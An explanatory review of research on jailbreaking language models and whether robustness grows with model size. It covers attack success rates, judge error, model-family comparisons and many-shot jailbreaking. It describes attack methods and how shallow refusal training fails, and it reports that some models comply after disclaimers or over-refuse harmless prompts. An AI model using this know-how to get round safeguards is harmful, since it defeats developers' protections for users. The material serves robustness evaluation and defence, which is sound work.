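# Jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and model scale

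## What counts as a jailbreak, as robustness and as scale?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in 2022, and developers have trained their models against them ever since. Adversarial robustness, a broader property, is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it fail.

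Whether larger and more capable language models are harder to jailbreak bears on alignment by default, the view that models will come to behave safely as they grow more capable, with little effort aimed at safety. The question is easy to get wrong because published studies count different things as a success and use "scale" for at least five different quantities.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how refusal fails

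Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge body of text. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training then teaches it to refuse some of them. During safety training, human raters or another model score its replies, and developers adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

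Refusal training changes when a model uses the abilities it learned in pretraining, but doesn't remove them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an alternative in which harmful material is removed from the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the ability. This looks more promising for complex harms such as weapons development than for simple ones such as offensive text.

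According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce a refusal. Making refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training brought it to about the safety level of a trained one. If a reply starts in some other way, the training does little to stop it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives two reasons why the change is concentrated in the opening. People put refusals at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Developers also penalise large departures from the original model, so training makes a small change where it most affects the rest of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats this shallowness as a known property of current models.

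Refusal can also be studied through a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The difference between its average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones is called a "refusal direction". In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), activations lined up with that direction much less when the prompt was a jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes the refusal direction from a second one, which tracks whether a request is harmful, and reports that the two diverge in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is still present. If that is right, a model could detect that a request is harmful and still comply, so better detection of harm would not be enough to improve refusals.

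### Plain requests and requests under attack

Some models comply with harmful requests even without a jailbreak, which is a failure of baseline safety. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks separately for MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. They gave eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. They call the drop in the share of safe replies between the two the Resilience Gap.

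The overall rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Requests about violent crime had the lowest unsafe rate in plain form, 1.56%, but the largest gap, with a rate of 16.67% under attack. So a model that reliably refuses plain requests and scores well on ordinary safety tests may still be easy to jailbreak.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have refused because they detected the jailbreak, failed to understand the altered request, or produced replies that the scoring system could not read. Maple and colleagues cannot tell which. Refusing because of a detected jailbreak would be a kind of robustness, but a failure to understand the request would disappear in a more capable model.

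All of these figures are for models on their own. Commercial products often add filters on inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* explains in its account of the International AI Safety Report. "Safeguards" refers to both safety training and outside layers such as these filters. A product can be much harder to jailbreak than the model inside it.

Five kinds of attack turn up again and again in the research:

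- Gradient-based search uses a model's own parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt make compliance more likely, so it needs a model whose parameters are available.
- Rewriting attacks give the job to a second model, which revises the request in the light of each reply.
- Template attacks put the request into a ready-made frame, such as a role-play, that works for many requests.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its parameters.
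- Repeated attempts rely on chance: a model's replies vary, and one of them may get through.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests on a given model.

### What an attack success rate measures

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), published rates generally count requests, which makes them very sensitive to how many attempts the attacker gets.

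If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ten attempts give about 10%, a hundred give 63% and 392 give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that had reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method had drawn 392 replies per request and kept the most promising, while the rival had drawn one reply per request. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier evaluation of the same model, with one attempt per request and a different judge, had found 31%.

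A fixed attempt budget can hide differences between models as well as create them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) imagines one model that complies immediately and another that complies only on the tenth attempt. With ten attempts allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that success rates dropped by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak prompt had to work more than once. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows, for two families of attack, that testing only one version of an attack misses requests on which other versions would have succeeded.

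The score also depends on which requests are tested. If 30 of 100 "harmful" requests are innocent questions on touchy subjects, a model that answers those and refuses everything else scores 30%. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment have this defect. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one where answering would clearly break the policy, two where it clearly would not, and seven that were borderline.

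A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether each reply counts as a jailbreak. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two target models truly comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge correctly flagged 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first model, but correctly flagged 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. Since half the replies are real successes, each measured rate is the average of the two percentages for that model.

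Real judges can do worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases, about 22%. Four other judges scored little better than chance on a balanced selection from the same pool. These replies were hard to judge because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so accuracy over all replies is surely higher. But the audit exposes a problem with measuring attacks that rely on repetition, since every extra reply is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for judge error. Judges were also slightly less accurate on the replies of smaller models, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

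The MLCommons judge has similar problems. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of violating replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The share of safe replies it flags must be lower on the benchmark itself, though how much lower is unknown. If it were 37.9% there too, even a perfectly safe model would get a violation rate of 37.9%, and the benchmark's overall rate under attack is only 18.65%. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as precise estimates.

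An attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with its attack, budget and judge. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran template attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of its training, with up to ten attempts on each of 200 requests and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as judge. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests with the pretrained model. Training on example conversations cut that to 50%. Training on preferences between replies then raised it to 67%, and a last stage, which rewards correct answers on checkable tasks, raised it to 90%. The later stages of training can change robustness a great deal even when model size stays the same.

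### Reading the curves

Researchers often plot such rates against quantities that vary by factors of thousands, so they put those quantities on logarithmic axes, where multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance. Models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, for example, are evenly spaced.

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^k, in which y varies as a fixed power of x. If a = 80 and k = −½, then y is 80 when x is 1, 40 when x is 4, 20 when x is 16 and 10 when x is 64. Each fourfold increase in x halves y, so each halving requires an increase in x four times as large as the last. A falling power law never reaches zero. Since log y = log a + k·log x, the graph of a power law is a straight line with slope k when both axes are logarithmic.

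Percentages are also hard to compare near 0 and 100, where they have little room to move. Log-odds spread out these ends of the scale. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are −4.6 at 1%, −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Raising an attack's success rate from 1% to 10% is therefore as large a step in log-odds as raising it from 90% to 99%. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

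### Five things people call scale

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of scale to look up, but models that run only part of their network for each token have both a total count and an active count. LFM2-24B-A2B, one of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark, has 24 billion parameters in total and about 2 billion active at a time. Maple and colleagues sort models by the total.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. By the standard approximation, which Ehghaghi and colleagues use to estimate the compute attacks require, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and working out how to adjust its parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so training a model of the same size on ten times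 as much text takes ten times as much compute.

Capability is a model's score on tests of ability. It tends to rise with parameter count and training compute, but better data or methods can raise it while both stay fixed, so it makes sense to reserve the word "scale" for parameters and training compute. A third quantity, inference-time compute, is the compute a model uses while answering, mostly to reason before it replies. It can vary widely for the same model.

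The loosest use of "scale" compares model generations. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 changed the size, the data and the safety training together, and OpenAI had seen many more jailbreaks by then. The newer model may well be more robust, but nobody outside the company can say which change was responsible. Comparisons within a model family (models of different sizes from one developer, built and trained in a similar way) come much closer to isolating the effect of size.

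### Why size could help or hurt

Larger models could plausibly be more robust because they understand rules better and are better at inferring what a user wants, so thinly disguised harmful requests should fool them less often. But they also follow instructions better, including an attacker's, and pick up patterns from a prompt more readily, which could make them easier to jailbreak.

The best-known account of why jailbreaks work is mostly pessimistic. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, labelled the replies by hand, and proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

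One failure is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the first two goals. On GPT-4, one attack of this type worked on 25% of requests, and a control version with its instructions reversed worked on none. The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The paper's clearest example is requests written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them and complied with 3%, while GPT-4 could understand them and complied with 34%.

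Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone will remove neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises. The method used to train InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, rewards good replies but also penalises drift from the original model and poor prediction of pretraining text, and both penalties remain at any model size. Mismatched generalization may even get worse with scale, since safety training has to cover each new ability. They conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can only flag messages it can decode.

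The argument about mismatched generalization is stronger than the one about competing objectives. A larger model is still penalized for drifting, but it may need to drift less, because it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones more finely and change only its replies to the harmful ones. The problem of competing objectives would then shrink with size but never quite disappear. The evidence is also indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not inspect how the companies had trained these models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis two years later, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the mismatched generalization hypothesis by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

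Their own comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 gave mixed results. The most effective role-play template worked on 97% of requests with the older model and 75% with the newer one, whereas encoded text worked better on the newer model. An attacker who could choose the best method for each request succeeded every time on both. The models also belong to different generations, so size is only one possible explanation for the differences.

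Encoding tricks have since become one of the weaker kinds of attack. In the MLCommons results they drew unsafe replies at most 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. Maple and colleagues warn that the low rate may not reflect refusals, because a model that cannot decode a request gives a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety. Once a model can decode the request, the attack works unless safety training covers the encoded form. An attack success rate can therefore rise as models become able to read disguised requests, and fall again once developers train them to refuse.

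## Are larger models harder to jailbreak than smaller ones of the same family?

Larger models are harder to jailbreak in some model families and easier in others, while in still others size makes no visible difference. The results disagree because studies count different things as a failure and because other factors, above all safety training, change along with size.

### The early comparisons

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) compared Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers to chat with a randomly assigned model and try to make it say something harmful, and collected 38,961 attempts. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is.

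Each size came in four versions:

- a plain pretrained model, with one example conversation in its prompt so that it would act as an assistant;
- the same model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- "rejection sampling", in which the prompted model wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two that the preference model rated least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the preference model scoring its replies.

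On the harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. All four versions started from the same pretrained models and faced the same pool of attackers, so this is fairly direct evidence that size improved robustness only when the parameters had been trained for harmlessness. Rejection sampling gave the most robust models overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was largely because those models gave evasive answers. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model matched their robustness.

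The trend depends on the measure, however. Workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The harmlessness score is a questionable measure for RLHF models in particular, because RLHF trains them to raise that kind of score. Each RLHF model was also trained with a preference model of its own size, so the largest model had the largest preference model. The workers' ratings have problems too. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rising to 0.49 when they only had to separate success from failure. The workers also weren't especially strong attackers, since the researchers informally found role-play attacks that worked on the RLHF model and don't appear in the workers' data.

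In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attack methods, most of them automated, against 33 models and defences. They found no link between size and robustness within six model families, whose sizes ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families, which they attributed to training data and procedure. They counted an attack prompt as successful if a classifier found the harmful behaviour in the model's reply. They fixed replies at 512 tokens because length alone could change success rates by up to 30%.

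### Newer families point in different directions

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to twelve models, first in plain form and then wrapped in published jailbreak templates. In both model families tested at several sizes, the jailbreak success rate fell steeply as the models grew. In the Qwen2.5 family, it fell from 70.8% for the smallest model to 12.6% for the largest.

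In Google's Gemma 3 family, by contrast, the share of unsafe replies rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 14.5% at 27 billion on *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which generates new prompts so that models can't have seen them in training. With 1,768 prompts per model, that rise is far larger than chance would produce, though the small dip between 12 and 27 billion could easily be noise. On an older leaderboard with fixed prompts, the safety scores of the smallest and largest models differ by only 1.1 percentage points. *SSP-Bench* also shows almost no size effect in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and an improvement with size in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

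*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models, which are existing smaller models trained to imitate a large one. The success rate of GCG, a jailbreak attack that uses gradient-based search, rose from 33.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 32 billion.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Failures, smallest to largest | Test |
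|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 7, 72 | 70.8%, 51.2%, 12.6% | Jailbreak templates (Pal) |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 1, 3, 70 | 65.6%, 53.8%, 17.4% | Jailbreak templates (Pal) |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6%, 14.5% | New adversarial prompts (Deniz and colleagues) |
| Qwen3.5 | 4, 9, 27 | 1.4%, 1.3%, 0.9% | New adversarial prompts (Deniz and colleagues) |
| gpt-oss | 20, 120 | 2.9%, 0.6% | New adversarial prompts (Deniz and colleagues) |
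| Distilled DeepSeek | 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 | 33.4%, 43.1%, 44.7%, 35.9%, 55.3% | GCG (Wu and colleagues) |

The DeepSeek result is the weakest of these. Requests with no attack already succeeded 34% to 42% of the time, so these models had little refusal behaviour to break. GCG did slightly worse than these unmodified requests at 1.5 billion parameters and almost 6 points worse at 14 billion. It helped much only at 32 billion, where it added about 15 points. Other attacks gave mixed trends. The success rate of one attack, in which a second model rewrites the request, rose from 27.8% for the smallest model to 36.7% for the largest, while ZeroShot's was slightly lower for the largest than for the smallest. The published tables also give identical figures for two attacks at all five sizes, which looks like a copying error. The models are also hardly one family, because DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter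 model on Llama and the others on Qwen.

The Gemma 3 trend is steadier, but the results for the 27B model contain an unexplained inconsistency. In the main results, it replies safely to 85.5% of prompts, but a table comparing two judges gives 13.5% for the same judge. The 27B model looks less safe than the 1B model on either figure, but the gap is much larger with the lower one. The comparison table includes no other Gemma 3 model, so it can't show whether the second judge would find the same trend.

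### What each study counts as a failure

Pal's judge counts an attack as successful when the reply does what the harmful request asks. Small models often give muddled replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply. Pal tracked these separately and found that they made up 31.1% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's replies under attack, compared with 1.4% for the largest. The judge must have counted some of them as successes too, because the smallest model's success rate and muddled-reply rate add up to 101.9%.

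SSP-Bench counts a reply as safe if it is a refusal or its content is harmless, so a model passes if it tries to help but produces nothing useful to a wrongdoer. A weak model's poor replies can therefore count in its favour in SSP-Bench, but against it in Pal's test if they contain harmful fragments. This could explain some of the contradiction, but the two studies have no model family in common, so we can't check by comparing their results.

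The attacks also differ. Pal sent the same templates to every model, while several of the HarmBench attacks search for wording that works on a particular model. A larger model could be better at recognizing well-known templates and still be vulnerable to a search, in which case the findings of both Pal and Mazeika and colleagues would be correct.

Pal suggests further reasons for the disagreement with HarmBench, including that most of the HarmBench models were larger than Pal's small ones. This difference in size can't fully explain the disagreement, because the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 fell from 51.2% to 12.6% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, essentially the range where HarmBench found no effect of size.

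### How much the templates add at each size

The templates seem to raise the success rate far more for small models, measured in percentage points. The increase was 59.0 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 10.8 for the largest, but the smallest model was also easier to jailbreak without the templates.

The difference mostly disappears on the log-odds scale. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the templates raised success from 1.8% to 12.6%, which multiplied the odds by 7.9 (from 0.018 to 0.144). For the smallest, they raised success from 11.8% to 70.8%, which multiplied the odds by 18.1 (from 0.134 to 2.42). That is the highest multiplier among the twelve models. The lowest is 5.7, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest fall between 6 and 11. In log-odds, the increases range from 1.7 to 2.9.

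So most of the large model's advantage existed before any attack. If the templates had multiplied the smallest model's odds by only 7.9, attacks on it would still have succeeded 51% of the time. The twelve models also ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as they did under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Pal's larger models are better at refusing harmful requests in general, but there is little sign that they have any special resistance to jailbreaking. For someone choosing between models, an ordinary refusal test gives roughly the right order but badly understates how often each will fail under attack.

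Small models average a slightly larger shift than large ones, 2.33 against 2.00, but the difference depends on a handful of replies. A success rate of 1.8% on 400 plain requests is about seven replies, and if a few of those are false alarms, the true starting odds are lower and the multiplier is higher. When Pal recalculated the shifts assuming that the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the gap between small and large models shrank from 0.33 to 0.03.

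### Two models that break the pattern

Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, failed on 25.4% of the wrapped requests. Llama-3.2-3B, which is nearly the same size, failed on 53.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B on 51.2%. To look for a reason, Pal measured how cleanly the activations of Phi and the smallest Qwen2.5 model separated refusing from complying. Under attack, the separation shrank by 41% in Phi and by 77% in the Qwen model, where it was already much weaker. This fits the idea that templates make refusing and complying less distinct inside the model. But Phi is almost eight times the size of that Qwen model, so the comparison does little to explain why Phi fails less often than models of its own size.

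Pal considers Phi's lead the least stable of the size results because it shrinks when muddled replies no longer count as successful jailbreaks. Even then, Phi fails on 16.2% and Llama-3.2-3B on 36.4%, so Phi's failure rate is still less than half of Llama's. A better reason for caution is that Phi's default settings always pick the most likely next token, while the Llama and Qwen models tested alongside it chose partly at random. That difference alone could have changed the success rates.

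The other exception is Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion total parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token. It failed on 41.0% of wrapped requests, much closer to the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than to the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This roughly fits a size trend if only active parameters are counted, but Mixtral is also the oldest model in the comparison, so less developed safety training is an equally good explanation. The mixture-of-experts architecture is probably not the cause, since DeepSeek-V3 also uses it and failed on only 12.0%.

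### What else changes along with size

Safety training is the hardest thing to hold constant when comparing model sizes. Developers don't publish enough detail to show whether a 1B and a 70B model got the same examples, in the same amount, with equally good feedback. Pal's Llama comparison uses small models from Llama 3.2 and a large one from Llama 3.1. Choosing another release can even change whether the larger or smaller model looks safer. Deniz and colleagues found the highest unsafe rate of any model they tested, 48.3%, in Llama-3.3-70B, and a rate about 15% lower in the 8B Llama model. The Tulu 3 experiment showed that training can change robustness this much without any change in model size.

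Small models also tend to run under different conditions than large ones. Pal ran every model below 8 billion parameters on a local machine, compressed to four bits per parameter, and reached the larger ones through online services. Those services may add filters, and they apply their own settings for how randomly a model picks its words.

To test how far muddled replies could explain the size trend, Pal made the harshest possible correction and subtracted all of them from the success rates. From the smallest model to the largest, the Qwen2.5 figures became 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, and the Llama figures 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3%. Most of the remaining fall happens between the middle model and the largest one, where Pal switched from compressed local models to online services. Earlier research that Pal cites found that four-bit compression usually changes refusals only mildly, so compression probably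 does not explain the whole drop. Pal did not run the same model both ways, which would show how much the switch explains.

The automatic judge's error also varies with model size. One person re-checked about 80 replies from each of Pal's models. Agreement with the judge, on the same kind of scale as before, was 0.91 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 0.71 for the smallest. Across all twelve models, agreement was lower where attack success was higher, with a correlation of −0.96. The judge is least reliable on the models that appear weakest, and we can't tell from the agreement scores whether it overestimates or underestimates their robustness.

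Some models have failures that can be identified without such a judge. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models, which score replies during RLHF, and models that rank search results, neither of which refuses requests. A reward model fails when small edits to a reply that people rejected push its score above that of the reply they preferred, which anyone can check by comparing the two scores. The attacks could run for up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each round, because the models looked misleadingly robust when the attacks were more limited. Comparisons between model sizes can be misleading for the same reason, since an attack that stops too early can make a model look robust when it only takes longer to break. Training against several kinds of attack at once made the models more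 robust without making them larger, and also improved their ordinary performance.

### Small models that only look safe

A model can pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to produce a harmful answer. In the factual part of SSP-Bench, 46.4% of the smallest Gemma 3 model's replies avoided a false answer, compared with 85.6% of the largest model's. A model that gets so much wrong is probably also worse than the larger one at giving harmful instructions.

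Two examples in SSP-Bench show why the Gemma 3 trend is hard to interpret. Asked for help manipulating a colleague, the 1B model refused outright, while the 27B model opened with a strong disclaimer and then gave the full advice. In the other example, neither model refused to help word posts so that moderators would not remove them. The 1B model offered only general tips, which counted as safe, while the 27B model supplied specific evasion techniques. Deniz and colleagues found other cases where the 27B model gave a disclaimer and then complied, but they don't say how much of the trend comes from lost refusals and how much from better answers.

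Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, raise the same problem. A model fails one by reproducing protected text, which it must have memorised. Wu and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 reproduced protected text in 11% of tests, and the distilled DeepSeek models in less than 1%. They count this as a strength of the DeepSeek models, but those models may only have memorised fewer books and songs.

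A bias toward one label can also look like robustness. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to label social media posts as hateful or normal, then showed them a false objection from a supposed human reviewer. They counted a failure when a model changed a correct label. A model that always answered "hateful", whatever the reviewer said, would get a perfect score on the hateful posts but be useless as a moderator.

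Real models show a milder version of this. Under the strongest attack on one dataset, Google's Gemma4-E4B changed 8% of its correct "hateful" labels and 66% of its correct "normal" ones, so it would have seemed robust in a test on hateful posts alone. Lu and colleagues also tried honest feedback, which argued for the right label. On another dataset, Gemma4-E4B had wrongly labelled about 29% of the normal posts as hateful, and honest feedback raised its accuracy on normal posts by at most about 4 percentage points. They conclude that a built-in bias towards one label can protect a model from false feedback but also stop it from learning from true feedback.

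If a small model refuses many harmless requests, its low failure rate on jailbreaks is weak evidence that it can recognise harm. Blanket refusal probably explains little of the Gemma 3 trend, because the 1B model answered 96.3% of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions and the 27B model answered 99.7%. The Qwen3.5 results are more doubtful, because all of the models refused between 16% and 21% of the harmless prompts while replying safely to more than 98% of the harmful ones. Those safety scores were also so close to perfect that they left almost no room for a size effect to appear.

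### What a difference between sizes can show

Comparing released models can show which is more likely to fail on a particular test. This helps someone choose a model to deploy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because other parts of the development recipe change with size too.

Isolating the effect of size would require several models pretrained on the same data, given the same safety training and run under the same conditions. Researchers would then attack each model with both fixed templates and adaptive searches, check the judge's verdicts by hand at every size, and send harmless requests in the same templates. Even then, "the same safety training" could mean that a larger model learns from the same preference model as a small one, or from a larger preference model. Ganguli and colleagues chose the larger one, as a developer well might, so their trend combines the effects of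 a larger model and a larger preference model.

Their study is still the closest of these to a controlled experiment, and it found a benefit from size only after RLHF and only on one of its two measures. The later results fit the view that larger models are better both at recognising a harmful request and at carrying it out, and that safety training determines which of the two matters more, but none of the studies tests this directly.

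The evidence counts against any simple rule that more parameters reliably make models safer or easier to jailbreak. Unsafe replies more than doubled between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, though better answers could account for the entire rise. Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, however, became harder to jailbreak with size, and Phi-3.5-mini was harder to jailbreak than a model nearly twice its size. Success rates also leave out how much computing power the attacker used, so two models that fail equally often may take different amounts of computing power to break.

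## Why are larger models often more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking?

Larger models tend to learn faster from examples in a prompt, and many-shot jailbreaking uses that ability to teach them to comply with harmful requests. Safety training makes a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contains no examples, but in the first experiments on this attack it did little to slow the learning. A larger model could therefore comply after fewer examples than a smaller one.

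Many-shot jailbreaking became practical during 2023, when developers expanded context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

### From 5 examples to 256

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used malicious requests on four topics, yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and innocent questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. Claude 2.0 judged the replies to the malicious requests, using about a dozen labelled examples, and agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies.

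Anil and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to jailbreak Claude 2.0 depended on the type of request. For insults, the attack passed a 50% success rate with about 8 examples and 90% with 256. Malicious requests needed far more examples, and even with 205, between 27% and 61% of attempts failed, depending on the topic. Their summary leaves out this variation, stating that the attack does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256.

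| Topic of request | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples | 205 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.4% | 3.9% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Deception | 1.2% | 18.4% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Discrimination | 0.8% | 8.2% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.0% | 11.7% | 39.8% | 57.4% |

On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. This failure is much milder than giving instructions for a crime, since the model only has to say yes or no.

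Some members of the team also repeated the test with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack in HarmBench's earlier tests of that model had a 2% success rate.

### Why they measured log-probabilities

Success rates are a poor measure of the effect of extra examples when successes are rare. Suppose the examples raise the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who draws 100 replies in each case will almost certainly see no harmful ones either time, and will conclude that the examples had no effect.

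Anil and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a harmful reply in advance and calculating how likely the model was to produce it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the reply's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole reply. The researchers could not include Google's models because Google did not provide the necessary probabilities.

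They report the negative of this number, which is 0 when a reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. A reply with a 50% chance has a negative log-probability of about 0.7, and one with a 1% chance has about 4.6. The number is easy to convert back into a success rate for a yes-or-no question, but not for a long reply. A harmful answer can be worded in so many ways that each exact wording is very unlikely, even from a model that is sure to comply. For long replies, the measure shows whether an attack is getting stronger, but not how often it succeeds.

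### A power law in the number of examples

On every task, the results followed the same formula:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, averaged over many requests and sets of examples (E stands for this average). It falls as the attack gets stronger. On the right-hand side:

- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
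- C sets the starting height of the curve, so a model with a higher C is more reluctant at first.
- α is the speed of in-context learning. Each doubling of n divides the first term by 2^α.
- K is a floor that no number of examples can get below.

If K is zero, the harmful reply becomes almost certain once the prompt is long enough. If K is large, the attack stalls. A developer would therefore like to push α towards zero or raise K. Raising C alone only postpones the point at which the attack works. (This law is about examples within one prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) deals with a different power law, over repeated attempts.)

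Anil and colleagues often describe C as the likelihood of a harmful reply with no examples. This is only loosely true, because the formula gives infinity when n is zero. They also tried a version with one more parameter, which stays finite at zero and fits the results better for small n.

### In-context learning and model size

Anil and colleagues found the same type of curve on harmless tasks. When they gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the negative log-probability of the right answer also followed a power law. They take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without also damaging a model's ability to learn a new task from its prompt.

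Matching curves are only indirect evidence, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Anil and colleagues used a simplified model to show how in-context learning could produce this one. In it, one component averages the information from all n examples. As n grows, the average stabilizes and the remaining gap in the attack's success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But that exponent is the same for a network of any size, so the simplified model can't explain why some language models learn faster than others.

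"Many-shot Jailbreaking" measured the effect of size by attacking several models from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitting a power law to the results for each. Larger models had a larger exponent α and tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply.

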